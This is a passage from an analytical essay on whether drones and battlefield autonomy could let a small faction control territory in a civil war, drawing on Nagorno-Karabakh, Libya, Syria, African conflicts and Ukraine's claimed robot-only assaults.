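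Biddle argues that these methods greatly reduce the damage that even twenty-first-century weapons and sensors can do. A more accurate missile is deadlier against a column of trucks on an open road, but an attacker still has to find a dispersed squad before hitting it. New weapons therefore mainly hurt armies that use the modern system badly, while giving armies that use it well another reason to hide and another weapon to use in combined arms.

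The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* argues that people announce military revolutions too early. It lists six inventions whose effect it says military thinkers of the day overestimated: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the aeroplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb. Several of these plainly changed war, so the list is better evidence that forecasts were exaggerated than that the weapons were unimportant.

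Biddle (2023), in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, applied the same reasoning to the war in Ukraine, where drones were widely used. He accepted that armies must keep adapting but saw little sign of "dramatic, discontinuous change". According to SIWPS, his institute at Columbia, he thought both sides had already adapted in ways that greatly reduced the effect of new equipment, and that the results looked more like those of the world wars.

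The argument also challenges the history behind the fear of robot armies. Andreski and Noah Smith both thought that armoured horsemen ruled because foot soldiers could not beat them. An article in War on the Rocks cites the historian Jeremy Black, who wrote that "the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry". On this account, cavalry dominated because the Roman institutions that once trained disciplined foot soldiers had collapsed. The article's writers, who are revising some of their own earlier views, accept that drones are a real innovation but doubt that they are a revolution. If they are right, a faction with drones might look unbeatable mainly because the army facing it is bad.

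A faction that met competent infantry would have a harder time. The infantry could survive in cellars and woods, and somebody would have to go in and drive them out. That takes small units whose leaders can act without orders, and a faction leader who trusts very few people may struggle to raise such units.

### Hiders and finders in the air

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) extended Biddle's reasoning to air warfare in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They argue that a second revolution in firepower began in the 1960s, when better electronics, materials and engines made both aircraft and air defences much deadlier. They quote the American general William DePuy: "what we see we can hit; what we hit we can kill". Each side therefore has to find the other without being found, which they call the "hider-finder" competition.

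A radar that searches the sky reveals its position by sending out signals. Its crew can switch it off, move it or rely on a warning from another radar farther back, but all of this takes training and good communications. Aircraft have almost nothing to hide behind in the sky, and a little damage can bring them down. Attackers use decoys to get radar crews to switch on their radars, jam the radars they can't destroy, and plan routes through the gaps. Drones face the same dangers as other aircraft, so their success should depend on the skill of the people on both sides and on the jammers, radars and communications that support them.

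Calcara and colleagues set this theory against three common claims about drones.

- Drones favour the attacker. If so, they should suffer few losses, strike defended areas successfully or systematically destroy air defences.
- Drones help the weak against the strong. If so, weaker sides should rely on them more, especially when close to defeat.
- Drones make close combat unnecessary. If so, armies should no longer need soldiers who fight for ground at short range.

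They tested the claims against the 2019–2020 campaign for western Libya, the Syrian civil war and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Enthusiasts had cited all three as proof of a drone revolution, so these should have been hard cases for a sceptic.

In Libya and Syria, drone losses varied with the quality of the air defences. The Tripoli government lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020, and could resume its strikes only after Turkey sent it missile batteries and jamming equipment. Russian air defences in Syria disabled more than 150 drones between 2018 and 2020. Rebel groups and the Islamic State also flew small drones, but these had little effect on the outcome of battles.

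Close combat also continued in Libya, where both sides used infantry and mercenaries to hold airports, highways and major junctions. The force of Syrian fighters that Turkey sent grew from about 1,000 in January 2020 to about 15,000 that summer, during what a UN envoy had called "the largest drone war in the world". Drones evidently had not removed the need for people to hold territory.

Drones tended to widen the gap between weak and strong sides. In Syria, for example, American and Turkish drones worked well against poorly equipped opponents. This pattern would hurt a poor rebel group with a few drones, but it could help a faction that had taken over a state's arsenal and faced lightly armed militias, because that faction would already be the stronger side.

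It is also not always easy to tell which side is strong. In Libya, the Tripoli government was the weaker side until Turkey came to its aid, and then it broke the siege. *Game-Changing Drones?*, a handbook chapter on wars from Libya to Ukraine, also emphasises outside support in supplying and using drones. A faction that cannot rely on its own country's factories may need an outside backer to become strong.

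### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region that other countries recognise as part of Azerbaijan, but Armenian forces had controlled it since the war of 1991 to 1994. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020 and won within 44 days. Its drone videos of Armenian vehicles exploding one after another persuaded many analysts that warfare had reached a turning point.

Azerbaijan had prepared for a long time. It spent about as much on defence as Armenia in 2000, but by 2020 it was spending $2.2 billion a year to Armenia's $638 million. Turkey also gave it drones, jamming equipment and skilled operators.

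Azerbaijan sent old An-2 light aircraft, converted to fly without pilots, over the front as bait. Armenian radars gave away their positions when they switched on to track the aircraft. Azerbaijan then struck the radars with missiles that home in on radar signals and with loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and crash into it. In the opening phase, its drones destroyed about sixty air defence systems. Many of Armenia's systems dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and some could not track small targets at all. Armenian troops also moved in large groups, in daylight and without air defence, and they lost about a third of their tanks.

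Infantry fought the most important battle. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines and climbed cliffs to reach the hilltop town of Shusha. Fog kept the drones away. The attackers relied on rocket-propelled grenades, anti-tank missiles and artillery as they fought street by street against some 2,000 Armenian troops with tanks. Once the town fell, Armenia accepted an agreement that gave up much of the land it had held.

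Calcara and colleagues count the Nagorno-Karabakh war as support for their theory. Azerbaijan was richer and better prepared, Armenian troops made nearly every mistake that the modern system is meant to prevent, and soldiers on foot took the town that decided the war. They also note that some of the same drone models had fared badly in Libya and Syria. Later in the war, more modern air defences and jammers brought down some drones, but too late to change the result.

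Azerbaijan's war with Armenia fits the theory less neatly than this suggests. One of the paper's tests for an attacker's advantage was whether drones could systematically destroy air defences, and in the opening weeks Azerbaijan's came close to doing so. The paper attributes this to superior skill and equipment. That is plausible, but if skill is inferred from the outcome, the theory could explain any result. A fairer test would rate both sides' skill and equipment before the fighting starts. Many governments and militias in civil wars are no better equipped than Armenia was, and often worse, so a faction might never meet the kind of air defence that makes drones fail.

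Shusha, too, can support either side of the argument. People had to take the town, but only 400 of them took it from a much larger garrison, after weeks of drone and artillery strikes had worn down the Armenian army. The battle is also little evidence about holding a hostile population, since nearly all of the town's Armenian residents had fled and Azerbaijan did not need any of them to inform on their neighbours.

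### Small drones and the argument since 2022

The main weakness of the hider-finder study is that it focused on drones with a take-off weight above 600 kilograms, such as the Bayraktar TB2. A companion article, *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), explicitly excluded small drones because their short range and light payload limit them to local effects. Both appeared before armies began using cheap small drones in enormous numbers in Ukraine. Those drones can hunt individual soldiers, so hiding has become harder for the infantry on whom Biddle's argument depends. His assessment of Ukraine dates from August 2023, early in that change.

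The companion article examines whether being small, slow and low-flying helps a large drone slip past air defences. It finds that small size shortens detection range only a little, that operators can adjust radars to stop ignoring slow objects, and that raised or airborne radars can detect low-flying aircraft. In response to the argument that the next generation of drones will get through, it predicts that air defences will improve too. But these conclusions apply to countries with modern, connected air defence networks, which few factions in a civil war have.

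Another criticism is that the share of drones shot down may be the wrong measure. Plichta, writing in the *RUSI Journal*, objects to research that assumes drones are easy to shoot down. He studied Ukraine's one-way attack drones from June 2022 to January 2025 and found that they did severe harm to Russia even though they were vulnerable to air defence. For example, if 100 drones cost $50,000 each and 90 never arrive, the attacker has spent $5 million on ten hits, which is a bargain if one of them shuts down a refinery for a month. But shutting down a refinery doesn't give the attacker any more territory.

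By 2026, the claim of a revolution in warfare had serious military support. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, argues that Ukraine is changing the doctrine of modern war. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a structural shift in military competition, because uncrewed weapons can kill from a distance, without risk to the operator, and cheaply enough to upset the usual economics of war. Sceptics answer that Ukraine is an unusual place to learn from. According to an article in Foreign Affairs, neither side controls the air there and both lost many of their best armoured units early on, so they probe fixed defences with small infantry groups, which are very vulnerable to cheap quadcopters. A civil war between weak forces might share some of those conditions, such as the lack of air superiority, without a continuous front.

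These disputes are about who survives on a battlefield, and a side can do well there without gaining control in Kalyvas's sense. Ethiopia's government fought several rebel groups with one of the most extensive campaigns of drone strikes in Africa. It still had to enter mediated peace talks with all of them, according to *Deadly skies* (2025), a policy brief from the European Council on Foreign Relations.

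## The case that drones help many sides to fight and few to win

Small drones are cheap and on open sale, so a faction's rivals can have them too, and so can the foreign governments behind each side. Some writers conclude that drones make civil wars easier to start and harder to finish, without bringing any side much closer to ruling the country. People who fear a robot army, by contrast, usually imagine a faction with machines facing opponents without them.

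### Easier to start, easier to join, slower to end

In March 2025, Schwartz and colleagues described three ways drones could have this effect, and cautioned that these ways won't apply to every war.

Drones may make civil wars more likely to break out because they give would-be rebels more reason to think they could succeed against a better-armed government. Air power used to be one of the government's advantages, but groups that could never buy a helicopter can now buy or assemble drones. Governments can also use drones to stop a rebellion early. China uses them, alongside mass internment, to help monitor the Uyghur population of Xinjiang. In January 2024 the Congolese army used a drone strike to try to crush a revived rebellion by the M23 movement. The strike killed many rebels, including their intelligence chief, but the revolt kept growing, partly because Rwanda backed it. Schwartz and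 colleagues expect more civil wars overall, but they don't show that drones make more rebellions possible than surveillance prevents.

Drones also make it cheaper, and above all safer, for foreign governments to take part. A government that sends drones instead of a battalion may lose only equipment and have no deaths to explain to its own public. China has hesitated to commit troops in Myanmar but has supplied the junta with drones. Rival powers can all reason this way, so both sides may get outside help, as they have in Sudan.

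Wars may then last longer, because foreign intervention tends to lengthen them and better-armed rebels are harder to defeat. Drones also hinder movement. An attacker has to mass troops and vehicles to break through a defended line. A defender with drones constantly overhead can see them gathering and send large numbers of cheap drones at soldiers crossing open ground. Each side can then stop the other's advance but has difficulty advancing itself.

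Schwartz and colleagues accept that one side can win quickly, as Azerbaijan did in 2020, if the other has few drones, weak air defences or poor tactics. Dnes.bg's *Украйна не е единствената бойна организация, която оформя автономна война*, a Bulgarian summary of a Foreign Affairs article, describes something similar in Libya and Ethiopia, where a few capable drones and competent ground troops drove back attackers who had massed without protection. Drones should therefore prolong wars when both sides can use them well, but may shorten them when only one side can.

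### How far drones have spread

American strikes caused the vast majority of drone-strike deaths between 2009 and 2018, but only 16 per cent in 2021. Schwartz and colleagues cite data from ACLED, which records conflict events worldwide, analysed by the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think-tank. Between 2018 and 2023, the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40, and the number of non-state groups that launched a drone attack rose from 6 to 91.

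Newer figures are higher but measure different things. Vision of Humanity's *Behind the evolution to a less peaceful world*, from the same institute, reports that drone attacks rose by about 11,500 per cent from a low base between 2018 and 2025. It also counts 565 armed groups that carried out at least one strike. That total covers the whole period and is not limited to non-state groups, so it cannot be compared with the 91 groups that attacked in 2023.

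Counts of attacks also vary by source. ACLED's *The War From the Sky* (2025) explains that ACLED counts several strikes on one place on one day as a single event, and strikes during active fighting as battles. The Guardian reported that in Colombia, ACLED recorded 38 drone attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted 61 and 333. Both counts rose steeply, but the ministry's 2025 total was more than twice ACLED's.

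The spread is uneven, too. Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones*, report that more than 90 per cent of non-state drone attacks took place in the Middle East and North Africa. Use is growing quickly across Africa as a whole. According to ČT24's *Užívání dronů se šíří napříč bojišti*, a Czech television report, 40 African countries have acquired combat drones and non-state forces use drones in 17. It says warring parties there used drones more than 1,600 times in 2026, up from about 300 three years earlier. But in Africa's jihadist conflicts, conventional bombing by crewed aircraft still causes about 80 per cent of deaths from air and drone attacks, according to La Región's *El yihadismo bate récords de víctimas en África con drones* (2026), which draws on the Africa Center for Strategic Studies.

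### When rivals have machines too

Drones make up for a small faction's lack of people only while its rival is short of drones. Suppose again that a faction has 300 people and 5,000 armed drones, and that its rival is a militia of 3,000 people with rifles and no drones. The faction can burn the militia's trucks and keep it off the roads. If the militia then obtains 5,000 drones of its own, it has as many drones as the faction and ten times as many people. If each drone in the air needs one pilot and pilots work in three shifts a day, the faction can keep at most 100 drones flying, even if all its people are pilots. The militia could keep up to 1,000 flying.

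If autonomy let one person direct 50 machines, 100 people on duty could run all 5,000. The militia's extra pilots would then give it no advantage in the air, though it would still have more people for checkpoints, repairs and negotiations with village elders. A small faction therefore has more to gain from autonomy than a large one, and is worse off if its rivals get remote-controlled drones before autonomous ones work reliably.

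Recent wars suggest that a lead in small drones doesn't last long. In June 2025 Tuareg rebels in Mali attacked a convoy with drones steered through optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot stop. Such drones had first appeared in Ukraine little more than a year earlier, according to Dnes.bg. Skills have also spread quickly. A spokesman for the rebels said Ukrainians had trained some of their members in a 30-day course in 2023, according to Daily Sabah's *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics*, though Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that it supports armed groups there. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026), a study of Myanmar for the UN's disarmament research institute, attributes the rapid adoption of drones to commercial parts, freely available knowledge, improvised production and networks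 that share know-how.

Governments also catch up. Myanmar's rebels built an early lead in drones after the 2021 coup, but DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) reported that the army was rapidly closing the gap and might pull ahead. In Mali, Russian forces brought in a new type of attack drone after a rebel offensive in April 2026. They and the Malian army have since retaken part of the lost territory, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Mali : la Russie déploie des drones kamikazes Lancet contre les rebelles* (2026).

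A brief lead might still be enough for a faction that acted fast. If it controlled a state's arsenal, it could use a year's advantage to disarm the provincial police, close the borders and seize the workshops where rivals might build their own machines. Closing the borders would be hard. In November 2026 customs officers in Burkina Faso intercepted 181 smuggled drones along with other equipment, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *تكنولوجيا السلاح... في قبضة «الإرهاب»* valued the whole haul at about €122,000. A rebel group could afford to lose several such shipments if one got through. But the spread of cheap drones is weak evidence of how fast rivals could copy the advanced AI and robot factories in Forethought's scenarios, which would be much harder to smuggle.

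Stalemate could also protect a faction that already held some territory. Arab Center Washington DC's *How Drone Warfare Prolongs Conflicts in South-West Asia and North Africa* argues that a weaker side with enough drones can survive by making sure nobody wins. A faction that took a province in the first week could be very hard to dislodge, but so could its rivals in the provinces next door, and their drones could reach its fuel convoys, tax offices and repair crews.

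### Whether autonomy favours the strong or the weak

The evidence so far is mixed on who benefits from drones. Allen (2026) concludes in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* that easier access to drones has given non-state groups an advantage. Kurtz, Lacher and Tull point out that few African governments previously had air forces strong enough to give them an advantage over insurgents, so combat drones could in principle help governments more. The Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises* reports no dramatic shift in favour of the armies that bought drones.

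Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?* discusses future autonomous weapons and criticises the assumption that cheap technology must help the poorer side. It describes a hypothetical American campaign against insurgents in 2035 and sets out five questions analysts should answer before predicting who would benefit.

| Question | Favours the weaker side if | Favours the stronger side if |
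|---|---|---|
| How much does each extra machine add? | A few machines achieve most of the effect, so spending ten times as much buys little more | Large numbers keep adding to a force's power |
| How reliable is the software? | Public software is good enough, or the weaker side accepts many mistakes | Good performance depends on combat data that only a large military has |
| What can the machines do besides attack? | Insurgents can watch government sites, which are in plain view | Constant surveillance exposes smuggling, ambushes and hideouts |
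| Who can get good components? | Insurgents can smuggle or make them in quantity | Only poor-quality parts reach insurgents |
| What stops the machines? | Nothing works well, so visible troops and bases suffer most | Only large, sophisticated defences work, and insurgents cannot field them |

The essay gives a historical example of why the last question matters. In the late nineteenth century, some French naval thinkers expected small, cheap torpedo boats to end the dominance of big warships. Navies responded with nets, fast-firing guns and a new type of ship, the destroyer, which was itself small and fast. The essay does not forecast whether autonomous weapons will follow the same course.

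If a loyal faction has captured the state's arsenal, it has the stronger side's access to components, data and air defences, but it also has that side's fixed targets, and holding territory adds to them. Its prospects may differ by region within one country, since it could dominate open farmland near its bases and fare badly in a city where its enemies can hide themselves and their drones.

### Where the violence goes

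Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, reaches a similar conclusion about indecisive wars from the theory that war is a destructive form of bargaining. Both sides would usually do better to agree at the outset on the terms that fighting will eventually produce. They often can't, because neither knows how strong or determined the other is, and each has reason to bluff. Fighting gradually reveals each side's strength and determination, but losing a hundred robots reveals much less about determination than continuing to accept heavy casualties does. If machines replace soldiers, leaders have less reason to avoid war, each battle reveals less, and the parties take longer to settle.

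If one side's robot army destroys the other's, the losing side still has its people and can refuse to concede and build more machines. Gartzke expects the winner to then attack the factories that make the robots and, if that fails, civilians. If only one side has robots, he expects its opponent to attack leaders, supply lines, allies and civilians rather than replaceable machines. He points to the Second World War, when Britain and the United States invested in bombers partly to avoid the casualties of trench warfare. Their crews could seldom hit military targets, and the two governments came to bomb cities deliberately.

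This would make a small faction's few trusted people the obvious targets. A rival that couldn't defeat 5,000 machines could still try to kill the commander, his technicians and the drivers who bring spare parts. An army of 100,000 can replace such losses much more easily than a group of 300. But 300 people are easier to hide or keep behind walls, at least if they don't have to go out and govern.

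Gartzke offers theory and historical examples rather than a statistical test, and he mainly discusses wars between states. In a civil war, people often live on the battlefield, and few combatants would say they lose little by fighting. War on the Rocks' *How Sudan Became a Laboratory for Drone Warfare, Thanks to Abu Dhabi* cites a UN official who said drone strikes killed over 1,100 civilians in Sudan between January and June 2026, about 80 per cent of recorded civilian deaths. These deaths confirm the danger to civilians, but they don't confirm his explanation for it, because both Sudanese armies still field many soldiers whom the other side could attack.

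Gartzke's conclusion also gives some support to fears of a robot army. Occupation became less attractive in the twentieth century partly because it took so much labour, and "heavy bombers and submarines are pretty poor at crowd control". He thinks cheap ground robots could do the patrolling and make occupation attractive again. He also shares Noah Smith's worry that elites could turn such machines on their own people, though he calls this part of the argument highly speculative. The two predictions are compatible if a faction first deprives its rivals of machines, because its robots could then patrol among people who could not strike back.

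### What supports the prolongation claim

A brief search found no statistical study from 2024 to 2026 that isolates the effect of drones on whether civil wars start, how long they last or how they end. Schwartz and colleagues rely on case comparisons and say only that drones have "arguably" lengthened Sudan's war.

Global trends are consistent with this argument but cannot establish it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 61 active state-based conflicts in 2024, the most since the data began in 1946. Fearon and Laitin found that the average age of ongoing civil wars had risen, but that rise came before any rebel group flew an armed quadcopter. Vision of Humanity's *Record conflicts drive peace to historic low as AI warfare surges* reports that the share of conflicts ending in a peace agreement fell from 23 per cent in the 1970s to 4 per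 cent in the last decade, but much of that period also came before cheap drones. Vision of Humanity also reports that foreign involvement in civil wars has increased by more than 175 per cent since 2010, a period that starts too early to separate the effect of drones from that of growing rivalry between their suppliers.

A simple comparison of wars with and without drones would be misleading too. Rebels who are crushed in three months have little time to buy drones and train pilots, while every side in an eight-year war has plenty. Drones would therefore appear more often in long wars even if they had no effect on how long wars last. Governments and foreign patrons may also send drones to the wars that are already hardest to win.

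The effect on movement has the best support of the three mechanisms, because observers can watch drones find and stop an attacking column. The effect on foreign intervention is plausible, but some patrons would have sent other weapons without drones. The claim about onset is the weakest, because supporting it requires knowing which rebellions would never have begun without drones.

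## Whether machines can hold ground without infantry

The war in Ukraine is the best test of the first premise, that machines can replace soldiers. Both armies depend heavily on drones, and Newsmax's *Zelenskyy* (2026) reports a Ukrainian claim that uncrewed systems now destroy more than 80 per cent of enemy targets. Ukraine is also short of soldiers, so it has a strong incentive to use machines wherever they can replace people. Where it still sends soldiers forward, machines probably can't replace them yet.

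Holding ground involves stopping attacks, taking positions and staying in them. There is strong evidence that machines can stop an attack, little evidence that they can take a position alone, and even less that they can stay there.

### A front with few soldiers in it

Drones and guided weapons have gradually enabled each army to find and strike any concentration of vehicles, guns or infantry at the front or just behind it, according to *The New Reality on the Battlefield*, a Bulgarian article from Fakti.bg that draws on the news outlet Meduza. Both armies have responded by spreading their soldiers out.

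A battalion defending six kilometres of such a front might put 30 soldiers in a dozen cellars and dugouts, about 500 metres apart, and hide its drone crews several kilometres behind them. Reconnaissance drones watch the roads and tree lines on the enemy's side. When a truck leaves a village there, a crew sends attack drones at it, and artillery may fire too. Mines close the obvious routes. An attacker driving eight kilometres over broken ground at 15 kilometres an hour stays in view for about half an hour. The crews can keep sending drones at him the whole time, so he may never get near the dugouts.

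The drones make the area difficult for the enemy to enter or cross. The soldiers in the dugouts do less of the killing than infantry used to, but they fight anyone who gets past the drones and keep the enemy from occupying the ground.

Those soldiers need water, ammunition and batteries, and supply trucks are as easy to see as an attacker's trucks. Ground robots increasingly deliver the supplies instead and carry the wounded back. According to Dagens' *Robots take the lead in Ukraine's latest battlefield move* (2026), the number of Ukrainian formations using ground robots rose from 67 in late 2025 to 167 by spring 2026, and the robots carried out more than 9,000 missions in March. By August they were carrying out more than 25,000 a month, or about 800 a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

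These are Ukrainian figures from UNITED24, a state-backed outlet, and they count trips of every kind. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) cites a defence ministry total of nearly 168,000 logistics missions since the ministry's battlefield software began recording them, and notes that robots are used much more for supply than for assaults. Most of the robots support infantry in dugouts, so their growing numbers are poor evidence that infantry is about to disappear.

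### How infantry still gets through

A belt that stops a column can let one person through. Fakti.bg reports that assault groups shrank from 10–15 people to pairs and single fighters during 2025 and the first half of 2026. They move at dusk or in bad weather and slip between the defenders' positions. Soldiers from both sides often end up on the same street without exchanging fire. These tactics are an extreme form of the dispersal and concealment in Biddle's modern system.

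People who arrive this way struggle to hold the ground they reach because they have few supplies and no reinforcements, but enough of them can still make a defender's position untenable. Russian forces used a similar approach to take the town of Dobropillia after months of preparation. They have advanced 20 to 25 kilometres in that area since the beginning of 2026, according to Fakti.bg. The thin front slows attackers a great deal, but it doesn't make the ground safe for defenders.

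Ukraine had to recover some of the land it lost to infiltration. Andrii Biletskyi, who commanded Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, said Russian soldiers had infiltrated roughly 85 square kilometres near the town of Lyman in ones and twos, according to Focus's *Без жодного піхотинця* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. His forces had to find them and clear them out. Someone usually has to check inside a cellar even when a drone can watch its door.

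### The claims of robot-only assaults

Since late 2024, Ukrainian units and officials have announced several attacks in which machines replaced the assaulting infantry. Most of the information about the latest large attack comes from the Russian side.

| Attack | Who reported it | Independent confirmation | How long machines held the place alone | People behind the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
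| Near Lyptsi, December 2024 | The brigade's spokesperson and officers | None reported | Until infantry moved in, right after the attack | Fewer than 100 |
| Kharkiv region, announced July 2025 | The brigade, with its own video | None beyond that video | Until infantry moved in, soon after the surrender | Not stated, but an infantry team was waiting |
| Undisclosed place, announced April 2026 | President Zelenskyy | None reported | Not stated | Not stated |
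| Near Lyman, 28 October 2026 | Russian military channels, with video | None from Kyiv by 6 November | They took nothing, on the Russian account | Not stated |

The attack near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, is the best described. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think-tank that follows the war daily, published an early account in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024). The account relied on a spokesperson who gave neither the date nor the exact positions, and the institute wrote only that the machines had reportedly destroyed Russian positions.

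The Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) describes the assault using interviews with officers of the Khartiia Brigade. Their commander gave them a week to organise an attack using only drones. They rehearsed it three times and moved the machines to their starting points two days ahead. Around 30 drones took part, including ground robots with machine guns or explosives, each with its own operator. Fewer than 100 soldiers were involved, including the operators, planners, logisticians and support staff. The assault took an hour or two. Infantry then secured the position, and Ukrainian troops still held it when the article appeared in February 2025.

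The planners also told the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, in *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones*, that they wanted to force the Russians to regroup, to prepare a further advance and to test how well the command centre worked with the drone crews. They did not mention holding the position with robots as an aim. The machines did the part of the assault most likely to kill an infantryman, but the attack needed about three people for every drone and more people afterwards.

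On 9 July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* describes how an aerial drone and then a ground robot exploded at the entrance to a Russian dugout. When a second robot approached, two surviving soldiers held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and a small drone guided them to the Ukrainian lines. Earlier infantry attacks on the position had failed.

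The Kyiv Independent's *In historic feat, Ukraine's 3rd Brigade captures Russian troops using only drones* (2025) attributes the story to the brigade's own statement. The brigade did not say when the capture happened. The video is strong evidence that two men surrendered to machines, but much weaker evidence that machines can hold ground. The brigade had planned from the start for infantry to clear the area after the strike, and the infantry occupied the whole tree line within 15 minutes.

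On 13 April 2026 Zelenskyy told defence-industry workers that an enemy position had been captured "exclusively" by uncrewed platforms for the first time in the war, and that its occupiers had surrendered. But the 3rd Assault Brigade had claimed the same first nine months earlier. Officials did not say where the position was or, according to Dagens, how long the operation lasted. Experts interviewed for The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) called the statement mainly a PR move. *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary republished by RAND, says that ground robots are becoming more important but that readers need not worry about "real-life Terminators" yet.

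404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* tried to identify the operation the president meant. It suggested a Khartiia assault north of Kharkiv, which the Wall Street Journal had described from Ukrainian footage as using 50 aerial drones and an unspecified number of ground robots. It dated the assault to December 2025, although the description closely resembles the attack near Lyptsi a year earlier. The assault is a poor match on either date, because the Journal mentioned no surrender and a brigade spokesperson said that the people sent in to secure the position found corpses.

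### Operation Vivaldi and the 28 robots

The largest recent Ukrainian advance to use ground robots was Operation Vivaldi, the 3rd Army Corps's counteroffensive north of Lyman. Defence24 reports that the corps announced the end of the operation on 14 October 2026 and claimed to have retaken 277 square kilometres. The corps said that robots with grenade launchers fired on Russian positions and then blew themselves up inside the fortifications. It also said that heavy drones had carried some robots behind Russian lines. Soha's Vietnamese report *Kế nghi binh của Ukraine khiến Nga tổn thất 2.000 quân* says the corps claimed that the Russians believed a whole assault group was attacking them. Russia's defence ministry dismissed the announced gains as a diversion and acknowledged only that small groups had tried and failed to infiltrate.

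Axe (2026), in *Armored assaults aren't dead*, gives the credit to infantry in armoured trucks, although robots got much of the publicity. Machines cleared mines and destroyed bunkers, but soldiers still had to ride in and hold the ground. Revishvili (2026), in *Operation Vivaldi*, names several brigades of the corps that took part in the first stage alone, and a brigade usually has thousands of people.

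Fakti.bg reports that preparation for the assault began in May, when Ukrainian forces started to disrupt supplies to the drone operators and electronic warfare teams of Russia's 20th Army. Over the following months, Russian frontline units lost much of their reconnaissance and fire support. Only then did Ukrainian assault groups advance from three sides. Ha (2026), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 17, 2026*, also partly credits the assault's success to strikes that weakened Russian jamming. Zoria (2026), in *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight*, reports that armoured vehicles reached heavily fortified positions without coming under drone attack, which analysts took as a sign of Ukrainian superiority in drones.

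A front that depends on drones can give way when an opponent attacks the crews and their supplies. A faction of 300 people would have far fewer crews than the Russian army had, so a rival might not need months to wear them down.

Drones also helped stop the advance. They and artillery on the far bank of a river halted the Ukrainians after 10 to 20 kilometres. The retaken land remained under attack. Ukraine's general staff counted an average of 7.4 Russian attacks a day in the Lyman sector in October, down from 8.4 in September, according to Obozrevatel's *Операция "Вивальди" разрушила российский "выступ" в районе Лимана* (2026).

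Two weeks after the operation ended, 28 ground robots reportedly attacked Russian positions in the same sector. Defence24 traces the story to a pro-Russian blogger and a Russian military channel. According to these sources, 20 robots carried grenade launchers and eight carried explosives, and drones defeated the attack after Russian reconnaissance spotted the robots. It is unclear whether Ukrainian infantry or aerial drones also took part.

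Russian channels had an obvious interest in showing a victory, but Axe (2026), who writes for a Ukrainian outlet, also judges in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that the Russian drones won. He expects the defeat to make little difference, because Ukrainian factories are making tens of thousands of these robots and a later attack could succeed. A report by the Ukrainian broadcaster Channel 24, *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026), likewise treats the attack as a valuable precedent in which Ukraine lost no infantry.

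Axe may well be right that a rich enough army can keep trying until robots break in, but a small faction might be able to afford only one attempt. Even if all 28 robots had reached the trenches, the eight carrying explosives would have destroyed themselves, leaving at most 20 to hold the position with their remaining ammunition.

### How much the machines do by themselves

Most of the weapons in these attacks were remote-controlled. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) summarises a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think-tank, which found that operators steered the ground robots at Lyptsi by hand. CSIS also concluded that no weapon on the Ukrainian battlefield was fully autonomous. Software helps with reconnaissance, target recognition and navigation, but no system in use handles every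 step from finding a target to striking it.

The most useful form of autonomy so far is terminal guidance, which steers a drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has chosen. The drone then no longer needs a steady radio link or a very skilled pilot at the moment when both are hardest to get. Based on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, CSIS reported that terminal guidance raised hit rates from 10 to 20 per cent to 70 to 80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, 100 hits take about 130 drones instead of 670, so a unit can do the same damage with roughly a fifth of the flights and far fewer pilot hours.

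Manufacturers might exaggerate such figures. Few drones had the technology at first. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the roughly two million it produced. Terminal guidance modules have since gone into mass production.

Software has also taken over some watching and listening. A network of acoustic sensors that covers about 20,000 square kilometres can identify a drone by its sound and alert the central command system within 12 seconds. The founder of a company that analyses intercepted Russian messages claims that its software replaces 99 per cent of the human work of transcribing and interpreting them. He is describing his own product, so the figure may be too high, but it is plausible that such software saves labour, which would help a faction that is short of people.

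Ukrainian units have also begun to use limited teaming, in which one crew launches a few drones together and software divides simple tasks among them. People still decide what to attack. In a true swarm, dozens of machines would share what each one sees, take over the work of any that were lost and carry on without an operator for each. They would have to search for and choose targets independently, which CSIS did not find machines doing, and keep exchanging information while an enemy tried to jam them. Nobody used swarm technology at Lyptsi, and the planners told UNITED24 that the main lesson was the need to coordinate ground and aerial drones better and to manage their communications better.

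Even a swarm would eliminate the need for only some of the people. If the Lyptsi attack had used one operator for every ten drones, three operators could have replaced about 30. Up to 70 of the original soldiers would still have been planning, moving and supporting the machines, so the total would have fallen by little more than a quarter. Better software could also reduce the planning, but people would still have had to get the robots to their starting points.

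### Jamming, mud and fog

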